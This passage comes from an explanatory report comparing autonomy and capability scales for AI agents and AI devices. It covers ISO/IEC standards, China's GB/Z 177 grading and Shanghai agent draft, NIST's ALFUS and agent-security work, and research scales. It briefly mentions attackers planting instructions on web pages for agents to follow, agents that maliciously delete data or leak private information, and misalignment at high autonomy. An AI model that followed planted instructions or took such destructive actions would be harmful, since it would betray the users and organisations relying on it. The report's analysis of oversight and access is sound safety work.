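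The specification comes closest to addressing severity in a short clause on side effects. ISO/IEC notes that people can't always restore a system's surroundings to their original state, and advises considering irreversible effects carefully in fields such as material processing and manufacturing. A supervisor can stop a milling machine that is cutting in the wrong place but can't restore the metal it has already removed, so even perfect control after a mistake may do little to reduce its severity.

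### Human oversight

ISO/IEC considers controllability a technical prerequisite for human oversight, which also requires someone to watch the system and decide when to intervene. *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 42105, extends TS 8200 to cover human control and monitoring.

The draft's scope statement refers to guidance for all types of organisation and doesn't mention levels of autonomy or oversight. The draft was at the ballot stage in November 2025, and by June 2026 ISO had listed it as a final draft, the last drafting stage before publication.

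### Is there a standard for AI agents?

No ISO/IEC standard specifically grades AI agents. SC 42 is the joint subcommittee responsible for ISO/IEC's general AI standards, and no project in its June 2026 work programme had "agent" in the title. The *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), from the subcommittee's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, reported 61 active projects.

The business plan mentions agents, but mostly as a subject for later. The working group on use cases and applications included "identifying potential projects" on AI agents in its 36-month plans, which would run to about September 2028. The group on data included data management for agentic AI in its 12-month plans. Neither item proposes a scale of autonomy.

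Several projects in ISO's June 2026 list could still affect how people describe agents:

| Project | Subject, according to its title | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42102 | A framework for characterising the methods and capabilities of AI systems | Draft standard at ballot |
| ISO/IEC 25589 | A framework for human-machine teaming | Newly registered |
| ISO/IEC 25880 | How organisations should implement human-machine teaming | Newly registered |
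| ISO/IEC TR 42109 | Use cases of human-machine teaming | Committee draft, comment period closed |
| ISO/IEC 22989, Amendment 1 | Generative AI | Draft amendment, voting closed |
| ISO/IEC 22989, Amendment 2 | None given | Newly registered |

ISO/IEC 42102 concerns what AI systems can do, which is different from how closely people supervise them and what they have permission to change. For example, an agent might be excellent at writing database commands but have no access to a database. A description of its capabilities would help someone judge the risk of giving it access, but only if they also knew what that access allowed.

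Human-machine teaming is closer to the subject of the autonomy scales. ISO/IEC 22989, as quoted by ORNL, a US national laboratory, defines it as "integration of human interaction with machine intelligence capabilities". A framework for teaming could describe how work is divided between people and machines in more detail than a single autonomy level does. A buyer could use it to judge how severe failures would be only if it also covered what the team's decisions affect.

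The second amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 is the most likely place for a change to the table or to the definition of an agent, because the standard contains both. But the amendment's title doesn't indicate its subject, and the project is newly registered, so it could still change considerably.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that also sets standards, has begun work specifically on agents. In December 2025 one of its study groups prepared a notice to SC 42, *LS/o on new work item of TR.ltf-AAI* (2025), about a new project called "Landscape of Trust Framework for Agentic AI". Judging by the title, the project is about trust frameworks, not levels of autonomy.

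Two other SC 42 projects may be more useful for testing whether levels track risk. ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI system logging, and ISO/IEC 25870 covers the data elements of incident reports. In June 2026 ISO listed the first as a final draft and the second as a newly registered project. If companies recorded each agent's level, permissions and hours of use in a common format, researchers could run the like-for-like test on real agents.

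### Scales for particular industries

Committees for particular industries can define a machine's task more narrowly than SC 42 can. For example, ISO 7334 (ISO, 2025) defines levels of automation and autonomy for earth-moving machinery. Like SAE's J3016, it is a taxonomy and sets no requirements for the machines.

IEC 60601-4-1, a 2017 technical report on medical electrical equipment with a "degree of autonomy", connects autonomy more directly with risk. It defines autonomy as the capacity to monitor, generate options, select one and execute it to perform a clinical function, with little or no operator intervention. These are nearly the same four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues separated. Unlike the definition in ISO/IEC 22989, this one doesn't require a device to be able to change its goal.

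The report guides manufacturers through risk management and usability engineering for devices that have some autonomy. It treats the degree of autonomy as an input to the analysis, not as a measure of risk.

An insulin pump that adjusts its own dose has more autonomy than a surgical robot that only copies a surgeon's hand movements, because the pump selects an action as well as carrying it out. The pump's manufacturer would have to analyse the danger of an overdose, while the robot's manufacturer would have to analyse unintended movements inside a patient. Either failure could kill someone, and the degree of autonomy wouldn't show which device was more dangerous.

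In December 2025, ISO listed a proposal to revise IEC 60601-4-1 as a technical specification, under a joint working group of its robotics committee (ISO, 2025). The proposed title covers medical electrical equipment and systems "employing a level of autonomy", while the 2017 title used "degree" instead of "level". Members had until 16 March 2026 to vote on whether to start the project, which would be scheduled to take 36 months.

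## How do Chinese standards committees grade AI devices and agents?

In China, a national standards series grades consumer devices that contain AI, and a Shanghai industry association has drafted a scale specifically for AI agents, something ISO and IEC do not have. Both scales use four levels, L1 to L4, and mainly grade how capable a product is. A government policy from May 2026 proposes sorting agents by risk, and it uses neither scale.

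### The national series for devices

GB/Z 177-2026, *Intelligence grading of artificial intelligence terminal*, is a series on grading "terminals", meaning devices such as phones and televisions. China's standards administration released the first part on 30 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Intelligence grading of artificial intelligence terminals* (2026), and three government departments launched the whole series on 8 May. "GB/Z" marks a national guidance document, which has less standing than a recommended standard such as the driving taxonomy, GB/T 40429-2021.

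*AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, lists nine parts of the grading standards. Part 1 is a reference framework and Part 2 contains general requirements. Parts 3 to 9 cover mobile devices, microcomputers, televisions, glasses, vehicle cockpits, speakers and earphones. TC28, the national committee for information technology, manages seven parts. TC242, the committee for audio, video and multimedia equipment, manages the other two, on televisions and glasses.

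Companies started selling "AI phones" and "AI computers" in 2023 without agreeing on what the label meant, and advertised functions often didn't match what buyers experienced. CCID (2026), a research institute of China's industry ministry, gives this as the reason for the series. The levels are supposed to show buyers what a device can do. The technology site Leitech describes them roughly as follows:

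| Level | What the device does |
|---|---|
| L1, response | Carries out preset commands, such as waking when someone speaks to it |
| L2, tool | Uses tools for particular tasks, but needs precise instructions |
| L3, assistance | Interprets complicated requests, asks for clarification, splits a task into steps, combines several tools and remembers earlier exchanges |
| L4, collaboration | Works with other devices by itself and responds to a situation without waiting for a request |

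The series describes its levels as levels of intelligence, but autonomy also rises with them. For example, the user of an L2 device has to spell out each request, while an L3 device works out the steps itself.

Testers assess a product's perception, cognition, execution, memory and learning. According to CCID, each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, and the tests use realistic scenarios, some common to all products and some specific to one company's product. One test route covers what a device can do offline with its own processor and storage, and the other covers what it can do with help from the cloud. The thresholds also differ by type of device, according to SESEC, so an L3 television and an L3 phone have passed different tests.

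L4 has a name but no criteria yet. According to the official explanation, a later revision will define it when the industry is ready. Leitech reports that an earlier proposal from a telecommunications industry association also had an L5, at which a device could place orders and pay for them without asking the user to confirm. The national series left L5 out, which Leitech attributes to the financial and data risks, giving the example of an AI that buys a graphics card while its owner is still hesitating. L5 would have tied a level to a specific permission, spending money, and so to a specific kind of harm.

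### What a vehicle cockpit must do

Part 7 covers the vehicle cockpit, meaning the equipment and software that drivers and passengers interact with, not the system that drives the car. The criteria below come from Code of China's *Intelligence grading of artificial intelligence terminal* (2026), a draft English translation:

| Kind of criterion | L1 | L2 perception |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Recognises at least 90% of spoken words in low noise and 80% in high noise; understands an instruction with conditions or several steps; starts tools such as navigation | Recognises 92% in low noise and 85% in high noise; detects the status of connected devices; obtains at least three types of information about conditions outside |
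| Interface feature | Reports the status and results of tasks in text; tells the user when a tool fails | Accepts several instructions, and instructions spread over several turns of a conversation |
| Safety | None as such | Recognises users by voice, face or fingerprint, which could help to keep strangers out |

L1 has no requirements for reasoning, planning, memory or learning, but an L3 cockpit needs most of these. Gasgoo's *MIIT Releases National Standard for AI Terminal Intelligence Grading, Smart Cockpit* lists four capabilities for L3: understanding complex requests made through several media, reasoning in steps, changing plans as a task proceeds, and learning from context.

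The biometric criterion is the closest to a safety requirement, but its limit for voices applies to false rejections, which annoy the owner, and not to false acceptances, which help a thief. A cockpit may reject at most 10% of the voices it should accept, so one that accepted every voice would meet the limit.

Warning the user about a failed tool could also matter for safety, such as when a driver relies on navigation that never started. The standard's example is only a spoken reminder that music has failed to play.

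A higher level should make some failures less likely. If mistakes on different words are independent, a cockpit that just meets the L1 figure for low noise will get every word of a five-word command right 59% of the time, compared with 66% for one that just meets the L2 figure. But the damage from a misheard command depends on what the cockpit controls. The L1 criteria require it to start tools such as a map but don't limit which other tools it may have, so one L1 cockpit might control only music and navigation while another could also unlock the doors.

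A car can have an L3 cockpit but only a Level 2 driving system. Someone who sees "L3" in an advertisement might mistake it for the driving level and stop watching the road.

### The first test results

A working group of the China Computer Industry Association published the first results on 17 July 2026. Sixty-six products from 17 companies reached L3, according to Caixin's *First L3 Certification Results for AI Terminals Announced* (2026). The full list is in ITHome's *First Test Results for AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Announced* (2026), although it names only 16 applicants at L3:

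| Type of device | L3 | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Microcomputers | 41 | 0 |
| Mobile devices | 11 | 0 |
| Televisions | 9 | 0 |
| Vehicle cockpits | 3 | 0 |
| Glasses | 1 | 1 |
| Speakers | 1 | 0 |
| Earphones | 0 | 3 |

Lenovo accounts for 37 of the microcomputers. The cockpits are from the Zeekr 9X, made by Geely, and two models from the carmaker GAC.

Of the 70 products on the list, 66 (94%) are graded L3, the highest grade currently available. Companies put their own products forward, so the list doesn't show what share of devices on sale would reach L3. Because almost every listed product has the same level, the level can't be used to predict which will do the most harm. A phone often has access to its owner's bank account, messages and location, while a television usually has access to much less, yet all eleven mobile devices and all nine televisions are L3.

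Leitech estimates that most unconventional AI gadgets of recent years would barely reach L2, including the Rabbit R1, a handheld device designed to operate mobile apps for its owner. If Leitech is right, the scale might rank a gadget that can act inside someone's accounts below a television, which has little access.

ChinaAET's *First L3 AI Terminal Test Results Announced in China* (2026) reported that three institutions ran the tests together. Independent laboratories may agree on results for some products but not others. In Code of China's translation of Part 8, on speakers, the test methods are in a "normative" annex, which testers must follow to claim conformity. The test methods for cockpits are in an "informative" annex, so two laboratories could test the same cockpit differently.

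Chinese policy may also reward higher levels. CCID suggests that local governments could vary trade-in subsidies by product level, presumably paying more for higher levels. The industry ministry plans a product catalogue that incorporates the series, and SESEC expects the grades to influence market access even though they are only guidance. These incentives would give companies a financial reason to aim for L3, whereas a law that treated levels as a measure of danger would give them a reason to aim lower.

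This is reasonable if the levels only certify quality, since a buyer is better off with a phone that understands requests. It becomes a problem if the subsidy encourages companies to add abilities without adding safeguards. Zhang and Gong (2026), two researchers at an institute of China's main planning agency, argue in *Setting a "Smartness Yardstick" for AI Terminals* that the standards should set graded requirements for data security and privacy. If each level had its own such requirements, an L3 grade would also give buyers some evidence about safety.

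### Shanghai's draft for agents

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's *Agent capability grading and evaluation method* (2026) covers software agents. It is a draft association standard, not a national one, and its number and publication date are still blank. The association's drafting notes of February 2026 name a Shanghai company, Kupasi Technology, as the lead drafter and recommend publishing the document as a voluntary standard.

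Its levels combine what an agent can do, how often it succeeds and who checks the result:

| Level | What the agent does | Success rate | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, basic | Follows single instructions or a preset workflow, with no authority to decide anything | Under 70% | Someone else checks throughout |
| L2, assisted | Completes tasks alone, within set procedures and tools | At least 85% | Someone else checks a sample of results |
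| L3, autonomous | Interprets vague requests, plans the work and delivers a finished result | At least 95% | The agent checks and corrects its own work |
| L4, collaborative | Sets task goals, coordinates other agents and people, and improves itself | At least 99% | The agent and others check that results are consistent |

An agent that succeeds 78% of the time matches none of these success rates. The draft's L1 column also lists obvious factual errors and untrustworthy conclusions as requirements, though the drafters presumably meant them as descriptions of weak agents.

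The draft adapts its definition of an agent from ISO/IEC 22989 but uses "autonomous" differently. An L3 agent decides how to carry out someone else's request, which ISO/IEC would class as automation. L4 is closer to ISO/IEC's idea of autonomy because the agent can set its own task goals.

If the success rates hold in practice, agents at higher levels fail less often, but people also check less of their work. Suppose each agent just meets the success rate for its level (taking 70% for L1), and a human checker catches 95% of the failures in the work they examine. An L1 agent fails in 30% of tasks, but the checker examines everything, so only 1.5% of tasks end in an uncaught failure. An L2 agent fails in 15% of tasks, and if the checker examines one result in five, about 12% of tasks end in an uncaught failure. If nobody else checks the L3 and L4 agents, and their success rates already include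 their own corrections, the figures are 5% and 1%. In this example, uncaught failures are most common at L2, where the agent still makes many mistakes and the checker misses most of them. Different assumptions could move the peak, so the level alone isn't enough to tell which agent leaves the most failures uncaught.

The requirements for each level cover five dimensions:

- perception and understanding, including memory of the conversation
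- decision and execution, including planning and the use of tools
- task delivery, including the quality of the result
- collaboration and evolution, including learning from past work
- safety and alignment, including keeping to the law and to users' values

These contain 13 narrower abilities. Assessors write test questions for each requirement, preferably at least ten, each with a reference answer and a maximum score. They run the agent, preferably in a sandbox, a simulated environment where its mistakes do no real damage. The overall score is the percentage of available points the agent earns. An agent passes a level if it scores above a baseline, which must be at least 80 and should be higher where safety matters more.

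When a test is graded by total score, high marks on some abilities can make up for failing another. If an L3 test gave each of the 13 abilities equal weight, an agent with full marks on twelve and zero on safety control would score about 92 out of 100 and pass a baseline of 80.

The Shanghai association says assessors should deduct points for harmful actions, such as maliciously deleting data or leaking private information, and may fail an agent that breaks the law or other rules. These penalties come closer to measuring how severe the harm could be than anything in the level descriptions, but they still depend on what the agent does in the test. An agent that never deletes anything in a sandbox might have write access to one spreadsheet at one company and to every customer record at another.

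The safety requirements also rise with the level. An L1 agent needs outside control throughout, while an L3 agent has to recognise risks in complex situations, start basic protective measures and keep a record. A high level should therefore come with better safeguards as well as less supervision. If L3 agents caused little harm, an analyst couldn't tell from the level whether the autonomy was harmless or the safeguards had worked.

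At L4, however, level is plausibly linked to severity, because the agent can find, verify and integrate new tools by itself, and each new tool may let it change more things. To limit the damage, a company would have to restrict which tools the agent can add, whatever its score.

Two assessors may also give the same agent different levels, because the draft lets them base the questions on a particular business and adjust the baseline and the weights. This makes sense for a bank that wants to know whether an agent can handle its loan applications, but a buyer would need the full test report to compare two L3 agents.

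### Risk tiers and decision rights

Other Chinese standards for agents cover how they connect. *Eight National Standards on AI Agent Interconnection Officially Released* (Ma, 2026) lists the topics of the eight guidance documents that make up GB/Z 185-2026, which include the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find each other, interact and call tools. None of these topics is a scale of autonomy or risk. A common way of describing agents could still help assessors if the descriptions included permissions.

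TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, deals with safety more directly. One of its standards, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services in general, not specifically for agents.

The *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* comes closest to grading agents by risk. China's internet regulator, planning agency and industry ministry issued this policy on 8 May 2026, the day GB/Z 177 launched. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains an English translation.

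The Opinions distinguish three kinds of decision: those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make by itself. Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and to have the final say. The categories apply to decisions rather than to agents, so one agent's work can involve all three. A travel-booking agent, for example, might search for flights freely, ask before paying for one, and leave the user to decide whether to cancel a holiday. The Opinions call for clear boundaries between the categories but don't assign particular actions to them. Geopolitechs points out that it is still unsettled whether an agent may make payments, delete files or approve loans automatically.

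The Opinions also call for tiered governance based on where people use an agent and what effects it could have. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which uses to permit and can require registration, testing and product recalls. In lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely mostly on companies' self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. They support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

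The Chinese schemes therefore grade different things:

| Scheme | What it sorts | Basis | Effect of a higher grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/Z 177-2026 | Consumer devices | Capability, with some interface features | A better label, possibly a larger subsidy |
| Shanghai draft | Software agents | Capability, success rate, supervision and safeguards | Evidence of ability for a buyer |
| Opinions, decision rights | Decisions | Who may make them | More control for the user |
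| Opinions, governance tiers | Agents in use | Setting and possible impact | More regulation |

An agent can have a low intelligence level and a high risk tier, or the reverse. An L1 agent that follows a fixed workflow in a hospital could face registration and testing, while an L4 agent that organises people's video games might need only a self-assessment. If the hospital agent were moved to a games company, its risk tier would probably fall even though its capabilities stayed the same.

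The governance tiers should track severity better than the intelligence levels, because the tiers take possible impact into account. But sector is a crude guide to impact. The closely supervised agent that could delete a company's customer database and an agent that only summarises documents might both count as office work, which the Opinions treat as lower risk. A regulator would have to look at the agents' permissions to tell them apart.

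According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think warnings about runaway agents wrongly assume that agents have unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that people can still limit an agent's spending, restrict its access and computing power, or shut it down. A spending limit of 500 yuan, if it works, caps the loss from overspending at that amount, whether the agent is L1 or L4. It doesn't limit the harm from a leaked medical record, so people would also need to restrict the agent's access to data.

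## What does NIST use to describe autonomy?

In its recent work, NIST describes AI agents by their tools, access and identity, without numbered levels. The Shanghai draft combines an agent's scores on many abilities into one total. NIST sponsored a similar attempt for robots two decades earlier and met some of the same difficulties.

### Three axes for robots

In 2003 NIST brought together government laboratories, the armed forces and contractors to work on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). The group wanted common terms and measures, so that buyers could specify how much autonomy a robot needed and testers could check whether the robot had it. It worked closely with the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which planned a large family of robots.

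NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007) defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act to achieve its assigned goals. Under this definition, a robot can be fully autonomous without choosing its own goals. ISO/IEC 22989 would class such a robot as automated.

Most people judged autonomy only by how much a person was involved. NIST's objection was that a washing machine needs nobody during a wash cycle, yet that doesn't make it highly autonomous. ALFUS therefore has three axes:

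- **Mission complexity** covers matters such as the number of subtasks, the amount of planning and the need to work with other robots.
- **Environmental complexity** covers terrain, obstacles, weather and radio interference, among other things.
- **Human independence** covers how much of the mission an operator spends interacting with the robot, and how much of the plan a person made.

One proposed measure of environmental complexity divides the number of moves a robot could make by the number that would be correct. In the middle of a flat, empty field, every move is correct, so the ratio is 1. If no correct move exists, the complexity is infinite. But the ratio can be the same for a wide bridge and one that barely fits the robot, so NIST suggested adding a separate grade for difficulty.

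The group called the three axes together "contextual autonomous capability". NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) defines "level of autonomy" as the human-independence axis alone. Anyone who quotes an ALFUS level therefore has to say whether it is a score on that axis or a total for all three.

### Combining the scores

To grade a robot, assessors split its mission into subtasks, score each subtask on the metrics, and average the scores upwards until the whole mission has a score on each axis. In an example from NIST, a subtask scores 6 on a metric with a weight of 1 and 8 on a metric with a weight of 1.2, which gives (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. The formula divides by the number of metrics instead of their total weight, so two scores of 10 would produce an 11. NIST listed whether the weights should add up to a fixed total as an unresolved issue.

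An average can also hide a serious weakness. In the NIST slides *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, Huang compares three ways to combine the metrics for mission complexity. Adding the scores is simple, but a robot could reach level 7 despite reacting far too slowly for its user. Taking the lowest score prevents this, but makes robots expensive to develop because they have to do well on every metric. A hybrid would add the scores within each of four categories and then take the lowest total.

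NIST's 2007 volume also sketches a way to combine the axes themselves. Each axis gets a score from 0 to 3, and the sum is the level. Level 10 is reserved for a robot at the very top of every axis. In paraphrase, the scores are:

| Score | Mission | Environment | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The simplest tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |
| 1 | Single skills or subsystem tasks | Static and simple, with low risks | Decides and sets waypoints, interacting 66–95% of the time |
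| 2 | Tasks for one vehicle, with limited real-time planning | Changing but simple, with medium risks | Approves decisions and sets tactical goals, interacting 36–65% of the time |
| 3 | Tasks for a team, with a lot of real-time planning | Highly changeable, complex and hostile, with high risks | Sets strategic goals and receives information, interacting 6–35% of the time |

A hypothetical robot searches a collapsed building for survivors. It works alone and plans a short way ahead, so it scores 2 for its mission. The rubble shifts and leaves few safe routes, which suggests a 3 for the environment, although nobody is attacking the robot. Its operator approves its decisions and is busy with it for 40% of the search, so it scores 2 for human independence, which brings the total to level 7.

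If the same robot searched an empty warehouse under the same supervision, its environment score might fall to 1 and its level to 5. If engineers fitted it with a hydraulic cutter, it could seriously injure a survivor, but none of the descriptions in the table would require a higher score. The detailed metrics for mission complexity include safety and risk only as one measure among many.

Very different robots can also get the same score. A remote-controlled robot on the hardest kind of mission in the hardest kind of environment gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, the same as a robot of middling ability on every axis (2 + 2 + 2 = 6). This conflicts with an earlier decision by the same group. *ALFUS Workshop #7 Summary* (Hui H., 2004) records that participants put every remote-controlled robot at the lowest level, however complex its mission, by giving the mission and environment axes a weight of zero.

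NIST reports a general consensus that a single number for all three axes is too simple. The axes also overlap, since a mission always takes place in some environment. The group had not settled whether a mission's complexity depends on how much a person helps. Some metrics also had no agreed unit. For example, an operator's workload might be rated "low", "medium" or "high", but the group had not decided whether to measure it by screens, mouse clicks or time spent looking away.

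Different kinds of robot were also hard to compare. A large vehicle can cross a wide ditch but not a narrow bridge, and a small one can do the reverse, so which is more capable depends on the route. Participants also asked whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a fully autonomous robot. They leaned towards assigning levels only within a context, such as aircraft or urban driving, which would make levels hard to compare across contexts.

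In January 2008 the group joined SAE as a committee on performance measures for unmanned systems, according to Huang.

### ALFUS and risk

NIST proposed that a mission's risk rises with the gap between the capability the mission requires and the capability the robot has. For a given mission, a robot with a higher score should therefore be safer, which is the opposite of what people would expect if they read autonomy levels as danger levels. But people may send more capable robots on harder missions, in which case the gap and the risk could stay the same.

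This was a hypothesis, and NIST called for further investigation. It is more plausible for the probability of failure than for its severity. A search robot that can't cope with shifting rubble is more likely to get stuck or fall, but the damage it does depends on its weight, its tools and whether anyone is underneath.

The 2004 workshop summary matches low, middle and high autonomy with low, middle and high procurement risk. Hui H. suggests that a programme manager could use this matching to allocate funding. Procurement risk here presumably means the risk that a robot will be late, expensive or unable to do its job, which doesn't indicate how many people it might injure.

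### The AI Risk Management Framework

ALFUS is for machines that act in the physical world. For AI in general, NIST published the *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The framework describes AI systems as operating with varying levels of autonomy, but it doesn't number or define those levels.

The framework describes arrangements between people and AI systems that range from fully manual to fully autonomous. A system might make a decision itself, defer to a human expert, or give a second opinion to a person who decides. NIST asks organisations to define people's roles and responsibilities in each arrangement, including who oversees the system.

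NIST expects organisations to assess risk in context. A hospital that used one model to draft letters and recommend drug doses would have to assess the two uses separately, even if a doctor approved every output.

### Tools and access

NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, from August 2025, deals more specifically with agents. That January, NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had held a workshop with about 140 experts on how to classify the tools that agents use. A tool here is anything that lets a model do more than produce text, such as a web browser, a payment account or a robotic arm.

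Participants suggested seven ways to sort tools: by function, access, risk, reliability, modality (such as text or robotics commands), ease of monitoring, and autonomy. Autonomy here means how far the agent can use a tool on its own initiative. It can vary by tool, so one agent could search the web freely but need permission to send an email. Sorting by risk would involve asking how severe the possible harms are, whether effects linger or compound, and whether they can be reversed. NIST notes that the answers depend on where the agent is deployed.

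NIST developed two schemes but did not settle on a single one. The first sorts tools by whether they help an agent perceive, reason or act. The search robot's camera would be a tool for perception, its route planner for reasoning, and its wheels and cutter for action. Adding the cutter changes this description but not the ALFUS level.

The other scheme sorts tools by what they can change and whether the agent works in a trusted environment. NIST gives an example for each combination:

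| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Looking up documents to answer a question | Using one application through its interface | A coding agent in a trusted code repository |
| Untrusted | Researching a question on the open internet | Using a web browser | Operating a whole computer |

Agents further to the right in the table can change more things. Agents in the lower row are more exposed to attackers, who can plant instructions on a web page hoping the agent will follow them. An unattended agent that only searches a company's own documents belongs at the top left. A closely supervised agent that can delete the company's customer database belongs at the top right, because it could do more damage.

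The categories are still broad. "Write" doesn't specify how much an agent can edit, and "read only" covers both public web pages and medical files, which an agent could leak without changing anything. NIST suggests dividing write permission and trust more finely, and says that a risk assessment would also need specific knowledge of the deployment.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), it has three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST noted that agents can now work autonomously for hours, but it set out to address whether people can rely on them and whether they can work with other systems.

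In January, CAISI had already asked the public for information on securing agents. The request, in the Federal Register (2026), mentions *least privilege* (giving a program only the access its task requires) and *zero trust* (checking each request for access, even from inside the organisation's network). NIST (2026) also asked for ways to limit and monitor how much an agent can access. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive replies, which NIST plans to use for voluntary guidelines.

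*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper on agents' identity, followed in February. Identification establishes which agent is making a request, and authorisation determines what that agent may do. If an agent logs in with an employee's password, it has all of the employee's access, whether it needs it or not. If it then deletes a file, the company's records don't show whether the agent or the employee did it. Giving the agent its own identity would let the company narrow its access and trace its actions.

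In presenting the paper, NIST (2026) located the risk in giving agents access to data, tools and applications. The *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project page also says that greater scale and autonomy bring new risks, so NIST does regard autonomy as relevant, though it offers no scale for it there. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that NIST now uses in places where it used to write "AI".)

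The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST used them for a blog post that describes many of the agents' security problems as ones that have troubled identity management for decades. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

Two other documents from autumn 2026 cover what can go wrong with agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines agents as systems that can interact with an environment, receive information and autonomously act towards a specified goal. Its advice is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks "with limited human supervision". The level of supervision therefore helps determine who the advice is for, but the definition doesn't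 divide agents into levels. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and other AI systems, open for comment until 18 December. It classifies attacks by features such as the attacker's goals and knowledge, and doesn't classify agents by autonomy.

None of this work has produced an official NIST autonomy level for AI agents. A supplier that advertises a "NIST Level 3 agent" would have to be using either its own scale or ALFUS, which NIST designed for robots.

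### One number or a description

Suppose a company lets its overnight document agent edit files it could previously only read. Its supervision hasn't changed, so its autonomy level stays the same. A description of its tools and access would record the change and show an administrator how to respond, such as by withdrawing permission to edit the most important files. An administrator who saw only a level of 7 would have to look up the scores behind it to know what to change.

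A number is still easier to use in a meeting than a description. Hui H. reports that one Army developer who tried ALFUS on a decontamination robot compared it to a thumbnail sketch and found that scoring forced people to think through their requirements. A buyer can also rank forty agents by number in seconds. Reading forty descriptions takes longer, and each one goes out of date whenever its agent gets a new tool.

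NIST's access table doesn't show whether a person approves each action, so a coding agent that waits for an engineer's approval can fall in the same cell as one that runs unattended overnight. The fuller list from the NIST workshop fills this gap by including autonomy alongside access, reversibility and monitoring. Some participants favoured combining several of these into one multidimensional scheme.

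## What scales have researchers proposed for AI agents?

Four groups of researchers have published autonomy scales for AI systems since 2023. Each scale has five or six levels, but they measure different things, so the same agent can rank lowest on one and highest on another.

### Autonomy and capability

The oldest of the four is now mainly of historical interest. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, graded progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. The team, at Google DeepMind, compared a system's performance with that of skilled adults, from "competent" (at least as good as the median) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). A separate scale graded autonomy:

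| Level | How AI and person divide the work | Examples of new risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | The person does everything | None |
| 1, Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | Loss of skill |
| 2, Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it | Over-trust, targeted manipulation |
| 3, Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | One-sided emotional attachment |
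| 4, Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does subtasks | Mass job losses |
| 5, Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Greater capability makes higher autonomy levels possible, but designers don't have to use them. A teacher might want an expert-level system to act only as a tool, so that students still practise.

Morris and colleagues didn't estimate the size of the risks or expect every risk to rise. They thought expert-level AI would probably make fewer mistakes in its tasks than less capable AI, but put more people out of work. They also assumed, in defining Level 5, that the AI acts in line with people's aims without continuous oversight and knows when to consult them. Misalignment, where an AI pursues aims people don't share, is therefore a danger mainly when someone gives Level 5 freedom to a system that isn't fit for it.

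"Levels of AGI" (2023) rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" and marked autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". Those ratings are out of date, but later proposals kept the paper's idea that capability and autonomy can vary separately.

### The user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user can be a person or another AI agent. Their five levels are named after the user's role:

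| Level | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Operator | Acts only when the user invokes it or approves the action | Plans and controls the whole task |
| 2, Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the agent's work or takes over at any point |
| 3, Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, asking for expertise and preferences | Requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
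| 4, Approver | Makes the decisions, contacting the user only if it gets stuck or an action needs approval | Approves or refuses, and can specify in advance which actions need approval |
| 5, Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level. At Level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports. At Level 2, the agent might read the reports while the user analyses the data. At Level 3, the agent proposes a plan and asks which literature to explore further. At Level 4, it chooses the datasets itself but asks for a password if it needs one. At Level 5, it delivers a finished report.

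This scale separates autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. IMDA's distinction between action-space and autonomy is similar. An agent that needs an engineer's approval for every command is at Level 1, even if it could delete a customer database. An agent that runs unsupervised overnight is at Level 4 or 5, even if it only summarises documents.

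Feng and colleagues think that autonomy brings new risks and worsens existing ones. They therefore recommend Level 1 for high-stakes work and Level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions. If developers followed this advice, the most serious failures might well occur at Level 1.

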